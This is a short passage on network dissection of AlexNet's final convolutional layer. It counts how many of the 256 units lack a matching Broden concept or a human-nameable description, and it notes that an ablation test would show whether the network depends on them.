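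An accurate statement about AlexNet's last convolutional layer would be that 157 of its 256 units had no Broden concept with an IoU above 0.04, and that people could probably name at least 95 of those 157. That leaves at most about 62 units with neither a match nor an agreed description. Finding out whether the network's performance depends on them would require an ablation test.
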